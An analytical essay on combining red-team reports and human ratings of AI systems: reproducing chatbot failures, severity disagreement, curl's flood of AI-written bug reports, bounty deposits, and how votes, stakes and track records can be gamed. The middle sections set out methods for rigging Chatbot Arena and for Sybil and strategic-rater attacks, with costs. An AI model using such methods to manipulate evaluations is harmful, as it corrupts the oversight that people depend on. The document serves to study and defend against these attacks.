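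Angell and Huseby oppose fixed budgets, which they think equalise voting power instead of people's control over their own lives. Someone badly affected by ten decisions has to split a budget across them, while someone affected by only one can spend the same budget on it. Equal budgets also don't guarantee that a minority gets its way in proportion to its size. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) examines a proposal to average people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Although everyone's preferences had the same total strength, a group with 30% of the population got its way less than 30% of the time, and almost never if its preferences were nearly the opposite of the majority's.

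A developer could give each rater 100 points to divide among 50 comparisons and weight each label by the points assigned to it. But paid raters usually have little at stake in the answers they judge, so their points would only show which comparisons they found important. Someone the answers do affect, such as a tenant facing eviction, would have no influence unless the developer had recruited people like her.

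## How should red-team reports be combined?

People can report a chatbot's errors even if no developer recruited them as raters. Suppose a city's housing chatbot tells a tenant she has 30 days to appeal against an eviction, when the law gives her 10. If she reports this, she is claiming that the chatbot can give this wrong answer, that it does so often enough to matter, and that the consequences are serious. Rerunning her question can settle whether the error happens, and a random sample of the chatbot's answers can show how often, so evaluators need to combine people's opinions only on how serious it is.

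### One case shows that a failure can happen

Suppose 200 testers try the chatbot before its launch and rate what they find from 0 (no problem) to 4 (severe). One gets the wrong deadline and rates it 4, while the other 199 find nothing and give a 0. The average is 0.02, the median is 0, and a majority vote clears the chatbot by 199 to 1. A method that estimates testers' reliability from their agreement with one another, such as Dawid–Skene, would also rate the one who found the error as less reliable. Yet when the developer resends that tester's question 20 times, the chatbot gives the wrong deadline 12 times.

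The 199 clean results are hardly evidence against the error. If one in 10,000 ordinary conversations triggers it, 200 people who hold one conversation each have only a 2% chance of finding it, so they would almost certainly find nothing whether or not it existed. At 100,000 conversations a day, the same error would mislead about ten people daily.

Even a large number of attempts can miss a type of failure. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attempts from crowdworkers, but Anthropic staff who tested informally found successful kinds of attack that were not in the data.

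Checking a report takes more than one rerun, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a failure appears in a fifth of runs, ten reruns have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. The checker also needs the full conversation and the same version of the model. A screenshot isn't enough, because it can be faked. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describes software reports that came with AI-generated pictures of screens that don't exist.

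A failure that reproduces is equally valid whether a professor or a beginner reports it, but in practice reputation seems to affect the verdict. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,942 reports from HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws in software, often for a reward called a bug bounty. When two reports had nearly identical content but different outcomes, the reporter with the higher reputation tended to get the better outcome. Some pairs may have differed in ways the text didn't show, such as whether the bounty covered the affected system.

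Having an AI model read the reports can't replace rerunning them. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge reports from their text, it accepted about 72% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% it would have reached by accepting every report. Newer models may do better. Test cases supplied with reports also need checking. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that software maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, the files or steps meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5.1% of other reproducers.

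Some failures are hard to prove safely. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) mentions a security company that earned nothing for reporting leaked private keys because reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. A tester can show that a chatbot gave dangerous instructions, but would have to follow them to show that they work. A specialist has to judge whether they would work, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure their crowdworkers knew enough to do this.

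### Testers' success rates are not failure rates

In Ganguli and colleagues' study, testers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. They were trying to make the models misbehave and chose subjects where they expected to succeed, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary conversations.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared the subjects that testers chose with those of conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The comparison included data from a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The table shows the share of each collection in five of the 20 groups of conversations that the study identified.

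| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic's testers | DEF CON | STAR's testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25% |

Bad advice, such as a wrong deadline, was the largest of the 20 groups among users' complaints, but testers hardly looked for it. The complaints are a biased sample too, since someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to flag the conversation. The systems also differed; for example, STAR's testers couldn't upload documents.

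STAR gave each tester instructions that a program had filled in at random. These included which rule to make the model break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, which group to target. This spread the attempts fairly evenly over the chosen risks but didn't make them resemble ordinary use.

To estimate how often users meet a failure, a developer can check a random sample of real conversations. If some subjects are rare, it can sample each subject $h$ separately and combine the results:

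$$\text{overall failure rate} = \sum_h s_h r_h$$

Here $s_h$ is the subject's share of real conversations and $r_h$ is its failure rate. Suppose the housing chatbot gets 10% of eviction questions wrong and 1% of all others. If 40% of testers' questions are about eviction, testers will see errors 4.6% of the time. If only 2% of users' questions are about eviction, users will see errors 1.2% of the time. The developer should still publish the 10% failure rate for eviction questions, because a tenant facing eviction needs to know it and can't learn it from the overall rate.

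Counting red-team reports is a poor way to combine them, because 40 reports of one error might come from 40 misled tenants or from 40 people who ran the same AI testing tool.

### People disagree about severity

Once the developer has confirmed the error and estimated its frequency, people can still disagree about how bad it is. Agreement among Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers was low, with a kappa of 0.32, partly because Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as just as far apart as ratings of 0 and 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, agreement rose to 0.49, and to 0.55 when they also left out ratings by the person who had made the attempt. Even 0.55 is low for a yes-or-no question about a transcript everyone could read.

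STAR tried to improve these judgments by matching raters to the subject. Its 225 testers held 8,360 conversations in January 2024, and two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken". Medical professionals judged medical answers, fact-checkers judged claims about public affairs, and members of a targeted group judged hate speech and stereotypes about that group.

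To test this matching, Weidinger and colleagues also had outsiders rate some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. Outsiders thought so less often, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Their figure is 39% in the paper's table and 30% in its text, and neither fits the 41% reported for each topic separately. The difference was clearest for hate speech, where the figure was 50% for group members and 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, group members' figure was 44%, close enough to the outsiders' 41% that chance could explain the gap.

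Raters from the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's remark. A developer therefore couldn't reproduce the group's judgments by raising every outsider's score by a fixed amount. Testers from the targeted group were not significantly better than others at getting the model to break the rule.

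In Weidinger and colleagues' study, if two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator from the same matched pool read both raters' explanations, then added a rating and an explanation. The study kept all three ratings. Many disputes were about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks the rule. An extra vote would settle such a case without revealing that the rule was unclear. The evidence that arbitration works comes mostly from Weidinger and colleagues' reading of the arbitrators' explanations, which they found thoughtful. Overall agreement was 0.50, but Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement differently, so we can't tell whether arbitration helped by comparing the two studies' figures.

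Computer security has a more formal system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The person scoring a flaw answers eight questions about it, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether the attack requires a user to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered several of the system's questions inconsistently, even for very common flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity. The design called for four flaws per person, so if the 68% includes anyone who changed at least one rating, a 25% chance of changing each rating would be enough to explain it. That is still a lot of change in a score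 that companies often use to decide what to repair first.

Giving experienced raters more weight might not help much. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with unclear questions than with raters' experience or knowledge of the manual, though an earlier study they cite found computer science students less accurate than security experts. If raters understand a question differently, clarifying it will probably help more than changing how much each answer counts.

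Breaking severity into smaller questions, as CVSS does, would make it easier to see where people disagree about the severity of an AI failure, but somebody would still have to choose the formula for combining the answers. Wunder and colleagues cite critics who say the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. For the housing chatbot, lawyers can say whether a court would accept a late appeal, but a wider group, including tenants, should judge how bad it is for a tenant to lose that chance.

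The combined result should show how much reviewers disagree as well as their average rating. If eight reviewers give the wrong deadline a 4 and four give it a 1, the mean is 3, a rating nobody chose. The developer could decide in advance that a failure needs urgent attention if, say, a third of reviewers call it severe. That threshold is a value judgment, but setting it beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient report.

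### The flood at curl

A report that nobody reads has no weight. The curl project, which maintains an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, has repeatedly had to decide whose reports to read first. In 2025, people began sending it large numbers of AI-written security reports, many of them worthless. *Copilot or Culprit?* puts the share that were real vulnerabilities below 5%.

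According to LWN, a technology news site, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

Reports kept coming after the junk disappeared. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that nearly all were written with AI's help, and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. If the volume doubles and the confirmed share triples, a team has six times as many real flaws to fix.

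Ending the payments may not have caused the improvement. Curl changed reporting platforms twice in the same period, and AI tools were getting better. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. But Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google's programme was still getting so many invalid AI reports in October that it stopped accepting reports about its products. Money may therefore still attract invalid reports, though one programme on each side is weak evidence.

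Curl closed its intake for a month in the summer. When it reopened in August, it received only seven reports in the first week, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. By late October it was receiving about ten a day. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* also describes a new limit of two open code contributions per person, whether or not they use AI. A cap like this is roughly the closest triage equivalent to equal voting, because it gives everyone the same maximum claim on reviewers' time.

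The curl project now sorts security reports by severity. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that since 26 October reporters have had to post low and medium problems publicly, where anyone can help assess them. Only high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of recent submissions had been below high, and reporters almost never understated a problem's severity.

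Red-team reports often overstate how serious a problem is, even when they are right that something is wrong. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, one rated medium and 44 low (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of them low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. The scanner found a real defect in 41 of the 45 cases, but was right to call it a vulnerability in only five.

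In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that curl should not ignore reports written by AI, because ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed whatever tool had found it. By then every report the project received had involved AI to some extent, so a rule against AI would have excluded them all.

### Reputation, rewards and deposits

Triage by reputation means reading reports from people with good records first. This saves time if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Oyama and colleagues describe a range of rules, which differ in how they treat newcomers. Immunefi, a bounty platform, allows new researchers one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. The Node.js programme on HackerOne went further and blocked people who had no record. Newcomers there must first build a record elsewhere, which is reasonable to ask of a professional but not of a tenant who has found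 a single error. Stenberg also expects to need to use reputation, and in *curl security moves again* (2026) he suggests considering reporters' behaviour in other projects.

Reviewers should start with the reports that have the highest expected harm, which aren't always the ones most likely to be right. Suppose a regular reporter has a 50% chance of being right about a flaw that would do 2 units of harm, and a newcomer has a 5% chance of being right about one that would do 100. The expected harm is 1 unit for the regular's report and 5 for the newcomer's, so the newcomer's should go first. Reviewers can't use this calculation if everyone claims the maximum harm, so they have a reason to penalise exaggeration.

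Bounties attract people who would otherwise spend their time on something else, but they also make unlikely claims worth submitting. A report with a 1% chance of earning $1,000 is worth $10 on average, so it is worth submitting if an AI tool can write it for $1. If each such report takes an hour to check, reviewers spend an average of 100 hours for every real flaw. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen complains that the whole burden of these unlikely reports falls on the organisation offering the reward. He proposes a deposit of perhaps $100, which honest reporters would get back even if they were mistaken.

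Some platforms already ask for deposits. Code4rena's *Bounties* requires 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency), which the reporter loses if the report is invalid. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* allows refunds for honest mistakes, but not for spam, low-effort or AI submissions, or exaggerated claims of severity. The penalty for exaggeration addresses a real problem, but the wording about AI is already out of date if good reporters use AI too.

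A deposit is a money stake, and it works by making people ask how sure they are. If the reward is $B$, the deposit is $D$ and every invalid report loses its deposit, reporting pays only when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{D}{B+D}$$

leaving aside the cost of writing the report. The table shows this minimum for different amounts.

| Reward | $25 deposit | $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.25% | 1.0% |
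| $1,000 | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |

A modest deposit deters reports that are unlikely to be accepted when the reward is $1,000, but does little when the reward is $10,000. The bottom row describes the tenant, who wants the chatbot corrected and expects no money. Unless she is certain that the reviewers will agree with her, she risks losing her deposit with no reward to offset it. Refunds for honest mistakes would solve this in theory, but she would still have to be able to afford the deposit and trust the developer to judge her honesty fairly. Cohen admits that a dishonest organisation could set up a sham programme to collect the deposits.

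Oyama and colleagues model what happens when such rules drive away good researchers as well. Attackers never submit reports, so they pay nothing, while fewer experts race to find flaws before they do. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find more flaws first. As checking becomes more expensive, stricter rules save more on it, until the savings outweigh the extra damage. The more a successful attack would cost the company, the higher checking costs must be before stricter rules lower its total costs.

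The model probably makes deposits look worse than they are because it includes no spammers. A deposit lost only for spam would deter them far more than it would deter experts. But the asymmetry also applies to AI, since a person who wants to misuse a chatbot needs neither a deposit nor a reputation, while a volunteer who wants to warn the developer might need both.

AI developers have an advantage over curl because they can automatically rerun the conversations behind many reported chatbot failures. They could therefore accept transcripts from anyone, free of charge, and test them before a person reads them. They could then apply deposits or reputation requirements only to people who send many reports that don't reproduce. Reviewers would still have to decide which confirmed failures matter most, and they couldn't safely rely on reporters to flag anything serious, as curl does. Security researchers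 rarely understate a flaw, but a tenant may not know that a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline until she has missed the real one. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the reports marked as minor and of those that didn't reproduce.

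## Which weighting rules can be manipulated, and at what cost?

A developer can expose most fake reports of chatbot errors by rerunning the conversations. Fake preference labels and forecasts are harder to catch. To change the combined result, an attacker needs extra accounts under equal votes, capital under money stakes, and a good record under track-record weights.

### One person, many accounts

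In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many people. If 1,000 honest raters have one vote each and one person joins them with 250 accounts, that person gets 20% of the votes. Weighting by money removes this advantage, because 100 tokens carry the same weight in one account as they do split across 100.

Some designers want a compromise that limits the rich, such as giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. Someone with 100 tokens in one account then gets 10 votes. But if they move the tokens into 100 accounts, each account gets one vote, for a total of 100. In general, if an account with $s$ tokens gets $s^a$ votes, dividing $S$ tokens equally among $n$ accounts gives

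$$n\left(\frac{S}{n}\right)^a = n^{1-a}S^a$$

| Votes per account | 100 tokens in one account | One token in each of 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One each ($a=0$) | 1 | 100 |
| Square root ($a=\tfrac12$) | 10 | 100 |
| Proportional ($a=1$) | 100 | 100 |

A person can gain votes by splitting their money across several accounts unless votes are proportional to money. Any rule that favours small accounts, including quadratic voting, therefore depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

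### Moving a model up Arena's leaderboard

Arena hides the models' names until the vote, which should stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that simple software could usually recognise a chosen model by the wording of its answers, with about 95% accuracy on well-chosen requests. An attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared.

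The researchers tested this offline, using about 1.7 million past votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. Many comparisons didn't include the chosen model, so the attacker needed about 45,000 comparisons to cast the 696 votes.

A rough calculation shows why so few votes are enough. Suppose a model has 20,000 votes and wins 60% of its comparisons against opponents of similar strength. It would need about 490 extra wins to raise its score by seven points, the gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026.

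Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. The Bradley–Terry calculation fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the attacker's favourite. For example, a dishonest vote against the model ranked just above it lowers that model's score. In simulations, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank, compared with more than 10,000 when the attacker voted only for the favourite. Both figures count every comparison the attacker sees. The more efficient attack depends on stronger assumptions, because the attacker has to recognise every model instead of just one, and its most effective version also uses the record of past votes.

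Defences work by making each vote more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number each account can take before the site blocks it, and the last term is the cost of the recognition software. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the researchers put the total at about $440. They estimated that refusing to count repeated requests would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would need new software for each request. At that price, 45,000 comparisons would cost $99,000. This would do much less to stop a company from promoting its own model, because the company could keep a record of its model's replies or mark them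 in ways only it can recognise.

Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. After the researchers contacted it in August 2024, it began adding logins and further tests to keep out automated voters. It said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. Neither study shows what an attack would cost against today's defences.

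One check the researchers propose looks for people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. An attacker can avoid it by following the public ranking except when the model they favour is involved. The site can catch some of these attackers by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for people who follow the alterations, but this makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. As with reliability weights, an honest person with unusual tastes can look like an attacker.

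Companies may also be able to climb the leaderboard without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which covers 243 models, argues that Arena gave a few companies much more access to data and private testing than others. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a margin of error of ±27 points, and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 21 points too high on average.

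Arena's *Our response* says that any company may submit as many versions as it likes, if Arena has capacity. It also argues that two scores for the same model, 1,069 and 1,054, were within the expected margin of error. That is a fair defence of the measurements, but picking the best of several scores exploits this kind of error. The advantage should shrink as the published model collects new votes.

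### Proving that a voter is a person

Email addresses are nearly free and phone numbers are cheap, so requiring a login raises the cost of a fake account, but not by much. Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each person exactly one credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning irises. Other systems could rely on passports or on people vouching for one another.

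A well-designed credential needn't reveal the holder's name. It can generate a different code for each website, so that Arena could recognise a returning voter without being able to link that person to an account elsewhere. But the issuer still has to check that nobody gets two credentials, which usually means keeping data derived from a person's body or identity document. People can't replace their irises as they would a stolen password. Authorities in Kenya in 2023 and Spain in 2024 ordered World to stop collecting scans.

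An identity check can also change who takes part. Someone with an eating disorder may be willing to judge chatbot answers about fasting anonymously but not after showing a passport, and some people have no passport. Losing those raters could distort the results more than a few fake accounts would.

Personhood checks don't stop attackers from paying real people either. If each verified person could judge 20 comparisons, an attack that needed 45,000 would require 2,250 people. Paying them $5 each would cost $11,250. Vote buying on this scale is easier to discover than software running on one person's computer, because any of the 2,250 people could report it.

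### Buying a majority

Bittensor weights validators' scores by stake, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting an account and instead needs more than half of the stake in a subnet. Lui and Sun found that in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake, which is at most four wallets in a subnet of 500. Medium-sized subnets typically required 1–2% of wallets to reach 51%, and some with more than 10,000 wallets required less than 1%.

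These figures measure how few existing holders would need to cooperate, not what an outsider would pay for a majority. Buying that many tokens would probably raise their price, and the attacker would lose money if the takeover made the tokens worthless. The largest holders already own their tokens, so they would only have to agree with one another. Some wallets may also have the same owner, which would make control more concentrated than it appears.

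Lui and Sun recommend capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets don't exceed. When they applied the cap to past data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. Using the square root or logarithm of stake instead only doubled or tripled that share.

But the test assumed that people would keep their tokens in the same wallets. If the cap were 100 tokens, a holder with 10,000 could divide them among 100 wallets and keep all their influence. The cap would achieve little unless Bittensor also limited how many wallets each person controls or made extra ones expensive.

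### Earning trust and spending it

Track-record weights take longer to exploit, but an attacker can build a good record on questions that don't matter. Suppose a rater gets 49 of 50 easy test questions right, for an estimated accuracy of 98%. The log-odds formula gives them a weight of 3.89, enough to outvote nine raters who are each 60% accurate. They then lie about whether a chatbot is safe to release. If the developer discovers the lie and counts it as one more wrong answer, their weight falls only to 3.20, still enough to outvote seven of those raters.

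The developer can limit the damage by capping weights, measuring accuracy on questions as difficult and important as the ones the rater will influence, and hiding which answers matter most. An attacker who doesn't know when the important question will come has to lie more often, which makes the lies easier to detect.

Extra accounts can also produce a false track record. There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, so someone with 1,024 accounts can submit every possible set of answers and guarantee that one account gets a perfect score. They can then abandon the others and present that account as an exceptional forecaster. With 20 questions, this takes more than a million accounts. A forecasting site that doesn't check identities therefore needs longer records before it gives anyone much extra weight.

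Anyone can manipulate confidence weights without preparation by claiming to be certain. A cap on weights limits this immediately, and a proper scoring rule discourages it on questions with checkable answers. Personal stake is also easy to fake if people only have to tick a box saying, for example, that they are tenants. Asking for a rental contract would stop many false claims but exclude tenants who don't have one.

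### Real people who misreport

Verified raters with one account each may still have a reason to lie. In the earlier example, three of five raters ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. B won the Borda count by seven points to six. If two of A's supporters falsely rank B last, B drops to five points and A wins. RLHF ranks answers by Borda count under certain conditions, so raters who understand this can help their favourite by voting against its strongest rival, even when the rival is better.

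Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters. One cares only about a reply's brevity, and the other only about its warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so the developer chooses A.

Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. A then appears worthless to them, so its total falls to 0.5. The developer chooses B, which gives the first rater 0.75 instead of 0.5 and the second rater nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a single rater who exaggerates this way can destroy almost all the value of the result, even if everyone else is honest.

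Under a strategyproof rule, nobody can gain by misreporting. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof RLHF method can fall to $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. The proof treats raters as voters and the chatbot's possible ways of behaving as candidates, so a strategyproof training method becomes a strategyproof voting rule. It then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which such a rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

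Both kinds of rule can pick an option worth far less in total than another. Suppose a rule always follows the same one of ten raters. That rater values option X at 1 and option Y at 0.99, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The rule picks X, which is worth 1 in total, although Y is worth 9.99. A rule that always chooses between the same two options does badly if everyone considers both nearly worthless. Drawing the deciding rater at random is fairer, but it can do just as badly if each rater has a favourite that is useless to everyone else.

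This is a worst case, and a strategyproof method with 1,000 raters may normally lose less than 99.9% of the possible welfare. Still, the result means that no formula can guarantee both honesty and good results without further assumptions. Population-proportional alignment, for instance, limits how much a group can gain by lying but doesn't remove the gain.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' remedy relies on such an assumption. It first estimates, from each rater's labels, how much that person values each quality of a reply. It then takes the median across raters for each quality and chooses the behaviour that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians.

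Suppose five raters value brevity at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 0.3. If the last rater claims a value of 5, the mean rises to 1.24 but the median stays at 0.3. That rater could change the median only by reporting a value below 0.3, which would move it further from their true value of 0.8.

This works with several qualities only if the developer can adjust each one separately, for example by making replies shorter without making them colder. Labels also give only rough estimates of what people value, so raters can still gain something by lying. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The method also assumes that a reply's value is a weighted sum of known qualities, a much simpler model than the neural networks developers use.

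Medians can also fail to reflect the views of people who care a great deal. The proof that the method approaches the best total welfare relies on the median getting close to the mean as more raters join. In the Pell Grant example, the median user would leave out the information that 20 of every 100 users badly needed, no matter how many raters took part.

### Paying for honesty with influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use future influence as the reward for honesty. In each round, raters state how likely one reply is to be preferred to another. The developer then learns from customers which reply was actually preferred and updates each rater's weight:

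$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat p_{ij}-o_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability rater $i$ gave for comparison $j$, $o_j$ is 1 if customers preferred that reply and 0 if they didn't, and $m$ is the number of comparisons in the round. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly weights fall. Everyone's weight falls over time, but more slowly for accurate raters.

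The penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so raters keep the most weight, on average, by reporting what they believe. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ to about 0.12. After those 100 rounds, a rater who is 70% sure every time and reports 70% can expect about three times the weight of an equally well-informed rater who always reports certainty.

Hao and Duan also prove that, over a long series of rounds, the combined judgment becomes almost as accurate as that of the best single rater. Equal weights don't achieve this, because they never shift toward the more accurate raters. A median doesn't either, and it isn't strategyproof in their model. This differs from Kleine Buening and colleagues' result because the two models make different assumptions about what raters want. Hao and Duan assume that raters under a median rule want the system to select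 their own report, so they try to guess where the middle will be. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, raters care about how the chatbot behaves.

This assumption also matters for Hao and Duan's method, which gives people a reason to answer truthfully if they want as much weight as possible over the whole period. Someone who cares about one particular decision may accept losing some weight to influence it. When $\alpha$ is 0.12, even a rater who is wrong about every comparison in a round loses only 12% of their weight. In the last round, that loss doesn't matter to them because there are no later rounds for it to affect.

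The method also needs an observed true preference $o_j$ for every comparison, which most preference projects don't have. If 60% of customers prefer brief replies, $o_j$ depends on which customers the developer hears from, and raters gain weight by predicting that mix. If the observed preferences come from clicks on a public website, an attacker with fake accounts can supply those too. Hao and Duan tested the method only on synthetic raters with randomly generated preferences, so their results don't show how people would respond to it.

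### Pushing a market price

In a prediction market, anyone can change the forecast by placing a large enough bet. Other traders can profit by moving it back, so many economists have expected manipulation to fade quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet with a currency they could donate to charity but not withdraw. Many of the questions were about AI.

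They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. This opened an average gap of about ten points between the raised and lowered markets. Other traders had closed 25% of the gap after a week and about 44% after 60 days, so more than half of it remained.

Markets with an above-average number of traders recovered faster, closing 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus closed 47%, compared with 23% for other markets, though this difference could be due to chance. An independent forecast is a plausible defence because it gives traders a reason to doubt a sudden change in price.

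Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets where moving the price would have cost more than about $2, so the pushes were very cheap. In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, a four-point push cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most. The manipulation again had a visible effect that faded over several days.

A manipulator's expected loss is even smaller than these amounts, because they keep the contracts they buy. If the true chance is 50% and someone pushes the price from 50 to 54 cents, they pay about 52 cents on average for contracts worth 50. They can expect to lose about 4% of what they spend, or roughly 60 cents on $15.72.

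None of this shows how easily someone could manipulate a market with millions of dollars in it. Moving the price initially would cost far more, and the chance of a large profit would attract more people to correct it. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that correcting the price would also be harder, because other traders would have to risk more money. Some of them might even take a large bet as a sign that the buyer knows something they don't.

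### When a leaderboard settles the bet

Traders can also manipulate the outcome itself. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a study of about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts on the price of Bitcoin. The researchers repeatedly found bursts of buying or selling on another exchange in the last seconds before a contract settled. They estimated that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones, or roughly $80 per contract.

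Markets on the "best AI model" have a similar weakness, because they settle on Arena's public leaderboard. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* describes a market that will settle on Arena's ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* offered a weekly version in August 2026. A Kalshi contract pays out if a company's model ranks first on any day before a set date, so a manipulator would need to succeed only once.

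A vote on Arena can therefore be worth money to someone with no connection to an AI company. Suppose a trader spends $4,000 on 20,000 contracts at 20 cents each and can raise the chance of winning from 20% to 70% by paying for votes. The contracts are then worth $14,000 on average, so the trader comes out ahead if the votes cost less than $10,000. But buying that many contracts in a small market would push up the price and reduce the profit. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows about $89,000 of trading by 378 people, which suggests that some of these markets are too small for an expensive attack to be profitable.

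A close race doesn't always let a manipulator change a market's result. In November, Arena's top two models both belonged to Google, so swapping them would not have affected a market on the leading company.

False votes also need to last only until the market settles. Under the rules of another Kalshi contract, on the top-ranked model, revisions to the leaderboard after the contract expires don't count. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes what can happen under such rules. In June 2026, a song called "Earrings" briefly topped Spotify's US chart, which Kalshi's traders had given about a 2.5% chance of happening. Kalshi paid the winners before Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth. Nobody has shown that a trader was behind the streams, and there is no evidence that the singer was involved.

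Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its suggestions are sensible. Market operators could wait for fraud checks before paying out, and could keep markets small compared with the cost of an attack. Settling markets on an average over several weeks would also help, since an attacker would have to keep the false votes in place for longer.

Forecasters' track records depend on the same leaderboard. Someone who forecasts which company will lead it next June, and then buys enough votes to make the forecast come true, earns a good Brier score as well as any winnings.

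### What each attack requires

The costs in this table come from simulations, small field experiments and the worked examples above. They show what was enough to manipulate a rule in one setting and are not current prices.

| Rule | What an attacker needs | Known cost | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per label | Many votes | About 700 to 3,100 votes to put a top-five model first on a simulated Arena | Limits on votes per account |
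| Equal per person | Many identities | The price of each extra account, or of paying a real person | Proof of personhood |
| Track-record weight | Time and a good record | 50 easy questions to outvote nine weaker raters | Tests that match the real questions, and caps |
| Confidence weight | A claim to be certain | Nothing, if nobody scores the answers | Proper scoring rules and caps |
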